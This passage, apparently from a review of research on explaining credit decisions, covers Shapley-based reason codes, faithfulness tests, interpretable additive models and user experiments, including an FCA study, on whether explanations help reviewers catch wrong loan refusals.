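The models predicted about equally well. Their AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, ranged from 0.774 to 0.781. The rankings also agreed closely, with a Kendall's W of 0.9775 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

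Ranks in the middle varied more than that average suggests. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, and a two-month payment delay in September ranked second in 93. But an indicator for using revolving credit in August had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The six inputs whose ranks varied most had average ranks between 24th and 37th.

The stable ranking at the bottom means little, because the input that came last in all 100 models, an eight-month payment delay in April, applied to only two of the 30,000 accounts and could hardly have had a large total. The August indicator, by contrast, applied to 52% of accounts. It was probably unstable because the data has nearly the same indicator for the other months, so the trees can use one month in place of another with little loss of accuracy.

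These results are moderately reassuring about reason codes, since the leading inputs hardly moved in the ranking. However, Lin and Wang ranked inputs over all accounts, while a notice or a reviewer's screen shows a ranking for one person. An applicant's third or fourth reason could easily be an input from the middle of the overall ranking, where the order was unstable, and Lin and Wang did not measure how often such reasons changed. They also kept the data and settings fixed. When a lender retrains its model, it adds data on new borrowers, so the explanations would probably change more.

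Lin and Wang recommend extra scrutiny before a lender relies on a highly ranked but unstable input to explain a decision to a customer. A lender could go further and run its own refused applications through several retrained models, then count how often the listed reasons change. The reviewer should know if a reason appears in only half the runs.

### From shares to reason codes

Nair and colleagues turn Shapley values into reason codes by first choosing an approved applicant as a reference. They divide the difference in log-odds between the refused applicant and the reference applicant among the factors, then select the factors with the largest shares. They use the fixed version of the method, which they call B-Shap (baseline Shapley). The lender then matches each selected factor to a standard phrase.

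They demonstrated this on 50,000 simulated credit card customers, with ten inputs and a cutoff of 25%. The reference had the 75th-percentile value on every input (after they reversed credit age so that higher values meant more risk) and a default probability of 1.6%. One refused applicant had a default probability of 29.4%. Credit age accounted for about 60% of the gap between the two probabilities, and inquiries over the past 12 months accounted for 31%. The reasons given for the refusal would be a short credit history and too many recent inquiries.

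The reference in this demonstration is a very safe applicant. The refused applicant was 3.24 above the reference in log-odds but only 0.22 above the cutoff, so most of the gap that the method divided was between an excellent applicant and a barely acceptable one. A reviewer deciding whether to override the refusal needs to know what accounts for the last 0.22. Nair and colleagues stress that their method works with any reference, including the nearest point at which the model would approve this applicant.

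Related inputs need grouping before the lender ranks them. A second refused applicant in the demonstration had a default probability of 85.8%, and the shares were as follows:

| Input | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Accounts 30 or more days past due, last 12 months | 31.3% |
| Amount currently past due | 28.9% |
| Credit age | 26.5% |
| Accounts past due, last 6 months | 16.6% |

If the lender listed these four separately, three of the reasons would be versions of the same one. When Nair and colleagues treated the past-due inputs as one factor, it accounted for 75.7% of the gap and credit age for 30.2%. The shares exceed 100% because total balance had a negative share. Splitting a problem over several inputs can also hide it, since each part may rank below a less important factor that has only one input.

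Adding up the shares of separate inputs doesn't generally give their share as a group. The three past-due inputs had shares of 1.850, 1.712 and 0.984 in log-odds, which add up to 4.546, but their share as a group was 4.476. The gap was larger for the two balance inputs, whose separate shares added up to −0.173 but whose group share was −0.328. Software has to recalculate the values with the inputs in each group switched together.

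Sudjianto and Burakov put card balance, limit and utilisation in one group because utilisation is calculated from the other two. A large share for the group doesn't determine whether the lender should write "high utilisation", "high balance" or "low limit" in the notice. The lender can simply show a reviewer all three values under the group's share, but needs a separate rule for choosing the notice's wording.

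### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Shanklin and colleagues show that established tests of how faithful an explanation is to the model can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a lender can't rely on such tests to settle these choices. They prove this mathematically for three tests, without running an experiment, and analyse five others in the same terms.

In their example of a joint effect, a short history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds, while delinquency adds 3. Suppose the lender can name only one reason and is choosing between utilisation and delinquency. The comprehensiveness test measures how far the score falls when the named factor is removed. It ranks utilisation higher, because removing it lowers the score by 4, compared with 3 for delinquency. The sufficiency test measures how much of the score remains when only the named factor is kept.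 It ranks delinquency higher, because delinquency adds 3 by itself, while utilisation adds nothing without the short history. Shapley values also rank delinquency higher here, with 3 for delinquency and 2 for utilisation.

A third test, infidelity, measures the error when the shares are used to predict how the model's output changes with its inputs. For the 21% applicant, the Shapley shares predict drops of 7 and 9 points when either input alone returns to the baseline, but the real drops are 12 and 14. The prediction is exact when both inputs return together. The test result therefore depends on which changes the tester tries.

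Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what the explanation claims about the model and which comparisons would check it. They also show that choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values is equivalent to applying one test of faithfulness. A vendor that scores its Shapley-based codes with that test would find them the best available only because it used the same standard to choose them.

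A reviewer looking for data errors should use a test that measures how the recommendation changes when one input changes. In the example above, that favours comprehensiveness over Shapley shares. Testing one input at a time would still miss a penalty that either of two bad factors can trigger, because the other factor keeps the penalty in place. A screen should therefore test single inputs first and then pairs.

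### The defence of Shapley values

None of this makes Shapley values arbitrary. Once a lender has fixed the baseline, the formula is the only way to divide the gap that satisfies a short list of conditions. The shares add up to the whole gap. Inputs that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares, and an input that never changes the output gets zero. (With the conditional method, "output" means the average over likely values of the absent inputs, which is how an unused input could get a share earlier.)

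Additivity is useful in an audit because anyone with the model, the applicant's data and the baseline can recompute the shares and check that they add up to the full 16 points. Changing one input at a time gives effects that total 26 points for the same gap, with no agreed way to reduce them to 16.

Shapley values are also consistent, meaning that an input's share can't fall if a new version of the model gives that input at least as large an effect in every combination. This follows from the formula, which averages those effects with fixed positive weights. If retraining raised the applicant's estimate from 21% to 25% and left the other three probabilities unchanged, utilisation's share would rise from 7 to 9 and history's from 9 to 11. A lender can therefore compare explanations across versions of its model, as long as it keeps the same baseline.

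The dependence on a baseline is easier to defend when the lender documents the baseline. Every explanation of a refusal involves some comparison, including one that subtracts scorecard points. If a lender records which reference group it used, how it grouped inputs and how it treated absent inputs, others can at least challenge those choices. But shares that add up correctly do not show that the baseline was appropriate, as Sudjianto and Burakov also caution.

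### Models simple enough to read

A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by using an additive model, such as logistic regression, in which each input contributes separately to the log-odds and the contributions add up. An input's share is then the difference between its contribution for the applicant and its contribution for the baseline, whatever the order of the inputs. At least in log-odds, this share equals the effect of changing that input alone, so the reviewer who subtracts the utilisation share would get the right answer.

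The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a more flexible additive model. It uses many small decision trees to learn a curve for each input, so risk can rise steeply above 80% utilisation but barely below 30%. A reviewer can look up the applicant's position on each curve. An EBM can also include terms for chosen pairs of inputs.

Schwartz and colleagues compared these models on loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lending platform. They trained the models, which used 87 inputs, on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans issued from then until the end of 2018. The AUROC was 0.674 for the EBM, 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.665 for logistic regression. Using XGBoost instead of the EBM would therefore have brought no gain. The EBM ranked about nine more pairs of borrowers per thousand correctly than logistic regression did.

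Their EBM lost little accuracy when they cut the inputs from 87 to the ten most important, and the smaller model is far easier to read. Adding up to nine pairs of inputs improved another accuracy measure, the F1 score, by at most 0.4%. One pair also produced a pattern that made no financial sense, in which people with high incomes and small loans appeared more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. Because the model displays its pairs, a lender could spot this pattern and remove it.

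This is good evidence that a model can be readable without losing much performance, but it comes from one dataset. Schwartz and colleagues also did not tune their initial models extensively, so a carefully tuned XGBoost might have done better. They treat the advantage of boosted trees over logistic regression as well established, and cite research in which machine learning could reduce the capital that banks must hold by 12.4% to 17%. A lender would have to run the comparison on its own loans.

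Small differences in AUROC can also hide large errors for some applicants. If an additive model correctly estimated 5%, 7% and 9% for the first three applicants in the opening example, it would give the fourth 12.4% instead of 21%, because it cannot represent the extra risk of the combination. If such applicants are rare, these errors would barely change the average accuracy. The lender could add a joint term for utilisation and history to the model, and the reviewer could then read all four probabilities from a small table without dividing the joint effect between the two features.

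## Risk analysts tested with eight kinds of Shapley explanation

In their April 2026 comparison of eight Shapley definitions, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether the choice of definition changes how well people decide. The team, from the University of Porto and the fraud-detection company Feedzai, showed 37 participants a model's score, either with an explanation based on one of the eight definitions or with no explanation, and collected 3,735 case reviews. None of the explanations reliably made participants more accurate, but several made them more confident.

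### The screen and the people using it

For each case, the screen showed a risk score between 0 and 1, its percentile, and a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest Shapley values. It also showed reason codes generated automatically from those values, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could look up the case's raw data and compare it with the rest of the dataset. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing.

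One of the two credit datasets covers 1,000 German loan applicants, and the other contains credit bureau data on US home equity lines of credit. The other three datasets cover card fraud, maternal health and income. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues pooled the reviews and didn't publish the number of reviews for each dataset or a separate result for credit. Their analysis accounts for differences in difficulty between datasets, but it gives only one overall effect for each kind of explanation. A kind that helped with loans and hurt with fraud could therefore appear to have no effect.

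Five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. The group knew a lot about the technology. Eighteen rated their machine learning knowledge as high, and 25 were already familiar with Shapley values. They knew much less about the fields the datasets came from. For four of the five datasets, which must include at least one of the credit datasets, no more than 13% of those who answered claimed any knowledge of the field. Loan officers probably know more about credit than about machine learning.

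### Accuracy, confidence and clarity

The paper gives these results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds ratio is the number by which an explanation multiplies those odds, so a ratio of 1 means no change. If participants without an explanation felt strongly confident in 30% of reviews, the odds would be 0.43, and an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise them to 0.68, or a 40% chance.

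The ranges in the table are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors. Accuracy and confidence are relative to showing no explanation. Clarity is relative to the average explanation, since participants had nothing to rate when they saw no explanation.

| Version | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68 to 1.44) | 1.58 (1.23 to 2.02) | 1.23 |
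| Counterfactual, by search | 1.02 (0.69 to 1.50) | 1.55 (1.20 to 2.00) | 1.25 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 (0.71 to 1.55) | 1.49 (1.16 to 1.91) | 1.17 |
| Counterfactual, by filtering | 0.79 (0.54 to 1.15) | 1.30 (1.02 to 1.65) | 0.68 |
| Zero baseline | 1.04 (0.71 to 1.52) | 1.20 (0.94 to 1.53) | 0.57 |
| Joint-marginal (draws each absent input separately) | 1.19 (0.81 to 1.74) | 1.20 (0.92 to 1.56) | 1.52 |
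| Marginal | 0.76 (0.53 to 1.09) | 1.11 (0.87 to 1.42) | 1.18 |
| Uniform (draws evenly from each input's range) | 0.84 (0.58 to 1.22) | 1.02 (0.79 to 1.31) | 0.79 |

The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to show that explanations make no difference. If participants got 80% of cases right without an explanation, the estimated range would be 76% to 87% with joint-marginal explanations and 68% to 81% with marginal ones. The experiment could easily have missed a five-point change in either direction, which would matter to a lender.

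Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations "consistently" increased confidence. All eight estimates are above 1, but four of their intervals include 1, and the uniform version had almost no effect. The intervals also overlap substantially, so the ranking of the versions is less certain than the finding that the top three raised confidence.

Confidence did not always rise with clarity. Participants found the zero baseline the most confusing and the joint-marginal version the clearest, yet both had a confidence ratio of 1.20. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend the marginal, joint-marginal and conditional versions for clarity, but warn that the conditional version inflates confidence. The conditional version can also credit an input that the model never used, as described earlier. On these figures, the joint-marginal version looks like the best choice, though only because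 participants found it clear.

Explanations did not save time either. A typical review took up to 16% longer with one than without, and reviews were slowest when the explanation used the zero baseline.

### When the score was wrong

Participants did much worse when the model's score was far from the true outcome. Each unit of error in the score multiplied their odds of a correct decision by 0.19, which would take someone from 80% accuracy to 43%. The paper doesn't define the unit, so it's unclear how large an error this is. Participants' confidence fell much less than their accuracy, with each unit of error multiplying the odds of higher confidence by 0.80.

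The pattern reversed when the model was uncertain, with a score near the middle of the scale. Participants were then much less confident (odds ratio 0.44), but their accuracy hardly changed once the analysis controlled for the score's error. They may have judged the difficulty of a case partly by how extreme the score was. That would make them poor at catching scores that are extreme but wrong, the errors a lender most needs a reviewer to catch.

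Accuracy may have fallen partly because participants followed bad scores and partly because some of these cases would have misled anyone. For example, a borrower with a spotless record may lose their job a month after the loan and default, and a reviewer who never saw the score would probably have approved that loan too. To separate the two causes, the experiment would have needed to include some reviews without a score or record each participant's initial answer before showing the score.

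### Does more confidence mean more overreliance?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations create a severe risk of automation bias, or overreliance on machines. The concern is reasonable, but measures of confidence and overall accuracy can't show that explanations create this risk.

Suppose that participants make 100 decisions, 80 of them correct. Without explanations, they are strongly confident in 30 decisions, of which 27 are correct. With explanations, they are strongly confident in 40. If the ten additional decisions are all correct, 37 of the 40 are correct, and strong confidence is a slightly better sign of a correct decision than before. If six of the ten are wrong, only 31 of the 40 are correct, and it is a worse sign. Accuracy and average confidence are the same in both cases.

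Overreliance can also increase without changing reviewers' accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time, and reviewers override 10% of its correct recommendations and follow half of its wrong ones, they are right 82% of the time. If explanations lead them to override 5% of the correct recommendations and follow 70% of the wrong ones, they are still right 82% of the time.

The paper doesn't report a comparison of how often people follow wrong scores with and without an explanation, which would be the direct test. The team released the review data, which contain the decision, the model's prediction and the version shown, so other researchers may be able to make this comparison.

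### Offline measures and human judgement

Developers often choose between explanation methods using measures that can be calculated without users. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether such measures predicted clarity or confidence. One was sparsity, the degree to which a few inputs account for most of the attribution. Another was a deletion test, which removes inputs in order of their stated importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. An insertion test puts them back and measures how quickly certainty returns. After adjusting for case difficulty and participants' experience, they found no positive association between the standard measures and either outcome.

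The averages for each version show the same pattern. Filtered counterfactuals did best on sparsity and insertion, and the zero baseline did best on deletion, but participants rated these two versions the most confusing. The joint-marginal version, which they found clearest, tied for the lowest insertion score.

The paper also reports that confidence was lower when explanations were sparser, which would contradict the common advice to keep explanations short. This result is hard to interpret because the sparsity formula gives lower numbers to sparser explanations. For example, two shares of 9 and 1 score 1.10, while two shares of 5 score 1.41. The paper does not make clear whether the researchers reversed the scale before testing it, and if they didn't, the finding means the opposite. Participants also saw only the top four inputs, so they could not see much of the difference in sparsity.

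Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with counterfactual explanations. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, they asked 167 online participants to rate 85 explanations for understandability, plausibility and other qualities, then compared the ratings with seven standard measures. Only one measure had a statistically significant correlation with overall ratings, a modest 0.31. That measure was how much closer the altered case was to real examples of its new category than to examples of any other.

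The preferred kind of explanation also varied by subject. People liked counterfactuals with fewer and smaller changes when the model classified mushrooms, but more comprehensive ones when it classified obesity levels. For heart disease, no measure correlated significantly with the ratings. With 25 to 30 explanations per subject, Liedeker and colleagues could reliably detect only large correlations. The ratings were also opinions, and an explanation that people rate highly may not help them decide.

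Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured performance instead. They invented an AI classifier, so they knew which part of each chart determined its answer. They then showed 200 people highlighted regions that overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and asked them to predict the AI's answers. People did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, with no further difference between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

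Large errors in an explanation can therefore reduce understanding, even if small improvements in a faithfulness score bring no visible benefit. Self-ratings were a poor substitute for the test because they tracked performance only when the explanations were fully correct. A lender still needs faithfulness tests, because its reason codes must be accurate whether or not reviewers find them clear. It also needs an experiment with reviewers to learn whether the explanations improve decisions.

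### What happened with professional analysts

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared their five professionals with the other participants only on overall results, so the comparison doesn't show how explanations affected the professionals. The professionals were about 12% faster on a typical review, with no clear difference in accuracy or confidence.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases that a retailer's model had flagged as uncertain, 500 for each type of screen. They could approve a purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

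| Screen | "Sure" of decision | Accuracy | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12% | 76.6% | 5.9% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 24% | 82.2% | 2.2% | 51 seconds |
| With SHAP | 27% | 81.9% | 3.2% | 67 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter, another attribution method | 33% | 80.9% | 2.8% | 66 seconds |
| With LIME | 36% | 83.2% | 2.6% | 58 seconds |

The score made the analysts faster, more accurate and more confident. Adding explanations slowed them down and did not significantly improve their accuracy. Confidence rose significantly with LIME and TreeInterpreter, but Amarasinghe and colleagues did not report a significant rise for SHAP, the method closest to those in the 2026 experiment.

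The analysts were more confident but escalated no less often. If they had become more willing to rely on their own judgement, escalations should have fallen. They did, however, decline fewer purchases with SHAP and LIME.

The analysts also saw two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random inputs and the other irrelevant ones, such as the last digits of an internet address. They could tell that these explanations were bad, and their confidence fell back to about the level with the score alone. But their accuracy stayed between 81% and 83%, about the same as with the real explanations. The fake explanations came last, so growing familiarity with the task can't alone account for the earlier rise in confidence.

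*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with the same three analysts. Half the purchases in its sample were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the later experiment. Accuracy was 62% with data only, 51% with the score, and 57% to 60% with the score and an explanation. The improvement from adding an explanation was not statistically significant. The score appeared to hurt in this experiment and help in the later one, so a lender should test its reviewers on files with a realistic share of bad loans.

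### From fraud review to lending

The retailer's fraud queue resembles a lender's referral queue in that people mostly see uncertain cases, and approving a bad one costs more than rejecting a good one. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted a missed fraud as costing three times the purchase value and a wrongly blocked purchase as costing 0.8 times that value. By that measure, even the score did not significantly improve the analysts' decisions, because it mainly helped them block fewer honest customers. A lender that counts only correct decisions could likewise overestimate the value of its screen.

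The results probably apply to a reviewer who gets a score and a ranked list of inputs and has a minute to decide, but they are weaker evidence about slower reviews. A loan officer may be able to request payslips, phone an employer or correct the credit file, whereas participants in the 2026 experiment had to improve on the model using only the data it already had. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that their analysts and the model were picking up the same signals, in which case an explanation would have added little.

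Feedback is also slower in lending. Fraud analysts normally hear about their mistakes because cardholders dispute fraudulent charges, though the experiment gave them no such feedback. A loan may take many months to default, so loan officers would have fewer chances to learn when an explanation is useful.

The fraud analysts Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed asked for explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data. None of these experiments tested whether such explanations, for example a utilisation figure shown with its balance and limit, help people find errors. A lender could test this by planting errors, such as a missing card limit, in copies of old files and counting how many its reviewers catch with and without the explanation.

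## The UK regulator's test of four explanations

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has run an experiment with planted errors, though with members of the public instead of loan officers. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five decisions on credit card applications, three of them wrong, and asked whether they would accept or challenge each one. People judged the decisions most accurately when they saw an overview of the applicant's data. They did worse with explanations of how the model had reached its decision, and worst when the explanation included the model's exact rule. Yet the people who saw the rule were the most likely to say they had enough information.

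Four of the six authors worked at the FCA and two at the University of Warwick. The research note gives their views and sets no expectations for lenders.

### Four versions of one message

Participants imagined that they had applied for the card. They read a profile, which they were to treat as true, and then a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers.

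The model was a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of thresholds. The researchers built it from credit files to predict whether someone would miss a scheduled payment in the next 12 months. It could use six inputs: debt collection accounts opened in the past two years, late payments in the same period, the share of credit already paid off, the share of the credit limit in use, annual income and total card limit. Each applicant follows one path through the tree, so the model might use one input for one person and four for another.

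The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one explanation, which stayed the same in kind for all five decisions.

| Explanation | Inputs listed | Details given |
|---|---|---|
| Data overview | All six | Average for past applicants, source of the data |
| Features used | Only those the model considered | Importance, whether each helped or hurt the application |
| Combined | Only those the model considered | All four details above |
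| Combined with rule | Only those the model considered | All four details, plus the decision rule |

Despite its name, the combined version left out the part of the data overview that listed the inputs the model had ignored. Participants in every group could still find those inputs in the profile.

### The three errors

Two of the five decisions were correct. The lender approved someone with no late payments or debt collection accounts, and refused someone with four such accounts who was using 96% of a £400 limit. In the other three, the lender refused people who, according to the researchers, would have paid on time.

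In the wrong-input case, the model used a record of one debt collection account, but the profile showed none. This was the only error participants could confirm by comparing two numbers.

The overreliance case involved an applicant with an income of £180,000, no late payments and 11% of the card limit in use. The tree rejected the application solely because the applicant had one debt collection account.

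In the ignored-feature case, the applicant earned £280,000 and had no debt collection accounts. The applicant's path through the tree used four inputs, including a late payment and the use of 80% of a £2,000 limit, but not income.

### Which errors people caught

The table gives the percentage of correct judgements with the data overview, and how many percentage points higher or lower that figure was with each of the other explanations. The last two rows come from survey questions participants answered at the end.

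| | Data overview | Features used | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong input | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Overreliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignored feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

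All the results were statistically significant except the differences for the two correct decisions and the rule group's result for the wrong input.

The overall score depends on the mix of errors, which the researchers chose. Reviewers shown the list of features used caught about 2 more wrong inputs per hundred than those shown the data overview, but about 11 fewer ignored features per hundred. A lender's decisions would need to contain roughly five wrong inputs for every ignored feature before reviewers caught more errors in total with the list.

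The comparison changes if people also have to know what went wrong. Participants who challenged a decision picked a reason from a short list, and the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives the share who picked the right one. For the wrong input, that share was 69% with the data overview and 78% to 80% with the other explanations. For the ignored feature, it was 61% with the overview and 41% to 45% with the others.

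Multiplying these shares by the rates of challenge gives the proportion of all participants who challenged the decision and identified the error. For the wrong input, this was about 64% with the overview and about 75% with the other three. For the ignored feature, it was 31% with the overview and 14% to 17% with the others. Compared with the overview, the list of features used helped nearly as much on the wrong input as it hurt on the ignored feature. This combined measure matters for reviewers because they have to correct the record as well as doubt the decision.

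Few people identified the overreliance error, whichever explanation they saw. Most of those who challenged that refusal said the algorithm had failed to consider something important. This was also true, because it had ignored the applicant's income.

### Better informed and less accurate

The explanations taught people about the model. When the researchers asked which change would most help a refused applicant, 67% of the overview group correctly chose having fewer debt collection accounts, compared with 83% to 85% of the other groups. The other groups understood better what drove the model's decisions but were worse at judging whether those decisions were right.

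The rule also seems to have made people think the algorithm had more of the final say than it did. Every message explained that the algorithm only helped staff find risky applications and would not refuse anyone by itself. In the overview group, 46% correctly answered a question about this, compared with 34% in the rule group. The rule ended in "then Reject the application", which may have made people overlook the earlier statement that a person was involved.

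Belton and colleagues point to a disconnect between people's confidence and their performance. The April 2026 experiment with risk analysts had a similar result, but its participants rated their confidence in each decision. The FCA asked its participants how confident they would feel about disagreeing with an algorithm "if you thought it was wrong". Someone could feel ready to disagree and still miss an error, so a more confident answer does not show that people overrated their own judgements.

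More worryingly, 78% of the rule group said they had enough information, yet only 31% challenged the ignored-feature refusal. A lender that chose its screen by asking reviewers which one gave them enough information would probably choose the rule.

### Checking that the rule was followed

The overreliance case shows how a rule can mislead a careful reader. The participant sees a refusal and learns that the lender rejects an application if the number of debt collection accounts "is greater than 0.5". The participant checks the number and finds that it is one, which is greater than 0.5. The lender has applied its rule correctly, so the matter appears settled.

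It is harder to judge whether one debt collection account should outweigh a £180,000 income, no late payments and light card use. The rule doesn't help with that, because it includes neither the reason for the threshold nor evidence of how such applicants usually repay. To challenge the refusal, the participant has to disagree with the rule itself. Among people who saw the combined explanation, 71% challenged this refusal, compared with 59% of those who saw it with the rule added.

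The wrong-input case came with the same explanation. Both applicants' tables showed one debt collection account, with the same average, importance and effect, and the same rule underneath. But 93% of the rule group challenged the wrong-input refusal, because the profile showed no such account. A reader could tell the two cases apart only by going back to the profile, although the data overviews did list different incomes, £40,000 and £180,000.

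### Two hypotheses

Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons for their results, but stress that they did not design the experiment to test either. One is that mistakes are easier to spot when there is less to read. In the wrong-input case, the list of features used had one row, while the data overview had six. They add that this advantage could reverse with a model that uses many inputs, because the list would then be long too.

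The other hypothesis concerns confirmatory information. When an explanation sets out the model's logic, people may check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the logic is sound.

Salience can't account for the whole pattern. In the overreliance case, the list of features used was again one row long, far shorter than the overview, yet people did worse with it. The length of the rule doesn't seem to explain its effect either. Adding a rule with one short condition lowered performance by 12 points in the overreliance case, while adding a chain of four conditions lowered it by 5 in the ignored-feature case. This is only weak evidence because the two cases differ in other ways, but it fits the confirmatory hypothesis better.

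The salience hypothesis draws on earlier work from Microsoft Research. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw how much it added for each feature. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the $350,000 figure stayed closer to that bad prediction than people who didn't.

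That gap almost disappeared in the fourth experiment when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra detail had overwhelmed people and made them miss the odd combination.

A similar message could help separate the FCA's two hypotheses. Some participants in the overreliance case could be shown a note that the applicant's income was four times the average. If the rule did harm because participants overlooked the income, the note should remove most of that harm. If they noticed the income but deferred to the rule, the note should make little difference.

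Another test would replace the rule with an equally long sentence about something irrelevant, such as how the lender stores applications. If the amount of reading is the problem, this sentence should hurt reviewers' performance as much as the rule does. A third test would include a case in which the lender broke its own rule. If the confirmatory hypothesis is right, people who saw the rule should be especially good at catching the violation.

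Asking people to decide before they see the explanation would be less informative, because both hypotheses predict an improvement. In the third apartment experiment, people who first made their own estimate were better at correcting the transparent model's mistakes. An early estimate could help because people notice the odd feature before they see the detail, or because they have formed a view to defend.

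### How far the results reach

With about 2,200 people in each group, the percentages are fairly precise, but the experiment had only one case for each kind of error. The 20-point drop for the ignored feature may therefore partly reflect the particular applicant, who earned £280,000 but had a £2,000 card limit and was using most of it.

Refusing that applicant may also not have been a mistake. The researchers called a decision wrong if it disagreed with their own prediction of missed payments; they did not check it against a real borrower's repayments. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, warn against treating a very high salary as enough to justify credit, because heavy debt or unstable work can outweigh it. Some participants who accepted the refusal may have wondered, as a loan officer reasonably might, why someone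 on £280,000 had paid late and cleared only 2% of their credit.

So the data overview may have helped people recognise mistaken refusals, or only made them more sympathetic to high earners. The explanations didn't make people more accepting in general, since nearly everyone still challenged the wrong input. But the only correct refusal was of an obviously risky applicant on £21,117. To tell these apart, the experiment needed a high earner whom the lender was right to refuse. If the overview group had challenged that decision too, its advantage would have been partly due to bias.

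All three errors were refusals, so the results don't show which explanation helps people catch a loan that will go bad. Participants also judged the decisions as applicants, who want to be approved, while a loan officer is responsible for losses. Three of the five decisions were wrong, far more than a reviewer would normally expect, which probably kept participants alert.

Every group received some explanation, because the researchers thought it uninformative to have people judge a decision without being told how the lender made it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the data overview was better than showing only the profile and decision. It shows only that the other three explanations did worse than the overview on two kinds of error. The model was also a small tree whose rule fits in a sentence or two, and most lenders' models have no rule that short to display.

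### Listing the data that the model did not use

According to the FCA's *Credit where credit is due* summary page, the FCA was surprised that a plain overview of the data did more to expose faulty logic than explanations of the logic itself. A likely reason is that a list of the model's reasons can't include a factor the model didn't use. In the ignored-feature case, all four rows of the features list were accurate, but income was missing. Of the explanations, only the overview included it, showing £280,000 beside an average of £43,166.

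For a reviewer's screen, this suggests adding a short limitation note under the reasons:

| Not used in this recommendation | Applicant | Average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | £280,000 | £43,166 | Applicant, not verified |
| Total card limit | £2,000 | £10,257 | Credit bureau |

No group in the experiment saw a note like this. Only the overview included a warning that the algorithm did not always consider all the information, and it didn't identify the unused inputs. That warning may have prompted people to look for an ignored feature. The overview also omitted the importance and effect of each input, which may explain part of its advantage. The case for the note is therefore inferred from the results, and a lender should test the note before relying on it.

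Freiesleben and colleagues give the note some theoretical support. They argue that an explanation that clashes with common sense shows only that the model errs for some applicants similar to this one. A reviewer who finds the debt collection rule too harsh hasn't yet shown that the rule gave the wrong answer in this case. An incorrect input or overlooked evidence can justify reversing the decision if correcting the input or considering the evidence would change the outcome.

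To meet the second condition, the extra evidence must be strong enough to overturn the refusal. Suppose the cutoff is 10%, and 14% of applicants with the same four inputs miss a payment. If only 6% of those who also earn over £200,000 miss one, the income overturns the refusal. If 12% do, the income counts in the applicant's favour but the refusal stands. The note would point the reviewer to the income without showing how much it should count. As Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge, lenders seldom have an estimate that includes the extra evidence, so the reviewer usually has to judge its weight. The lender can help by adding repayment figures for similar high earners, if it has data on enough of them.

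The source column shows that the applicant supplied the income figure. A reviewer who is considering overriding the refusal because of the £280,000 income should ask for payslips first.

The list is easiest to produce for a decision tree, where an input either lies on the applicant's path or doesn't. Logistic regression uses all its inputs for every applicant, and a model with hundreds of trees may use nearly all of them slightly. For those models, the note could list relevant facts in the file that were never inputs, such as the payslips in the earlier $12,000 example. The note should leave out anything the lender may not lawfully consider, and it should stay short, since a list of 80 unused items would again be too much to read.

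## Online loan experiments comparing explanation formats

While the FCA varied how much a message told people about one decision tree, Cau and Spano varied the format of the explanation. Their design separates the effect of a model's advice from the effect of explaining it. One group saw only the loan application. Another also saw the model's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its general accuracy. Four more groups saw all of this plus one type of explanation: similar cases, Shapley contributions, a rule or counterfactuals. No format clearly improved decisions, and participants followed the model more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

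### One application on six screens

Suppose the lender from the $12,000 example receives a second application. The applicant uses 30% of their card limit, has missed two payments in two years and has worked for the same employer for ten years. The lender's formula gives an 11.4% probability of default, just above the 10% cutoff, so the system recommends refusal. The table shows the file in each of the six versions, with invented figures for confidence, accuracy and similar cases.

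| Screen | What the reviewer sees | Question it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Application only | 30% utilisation, two missed payments, ten years in the job | Is the data right? |
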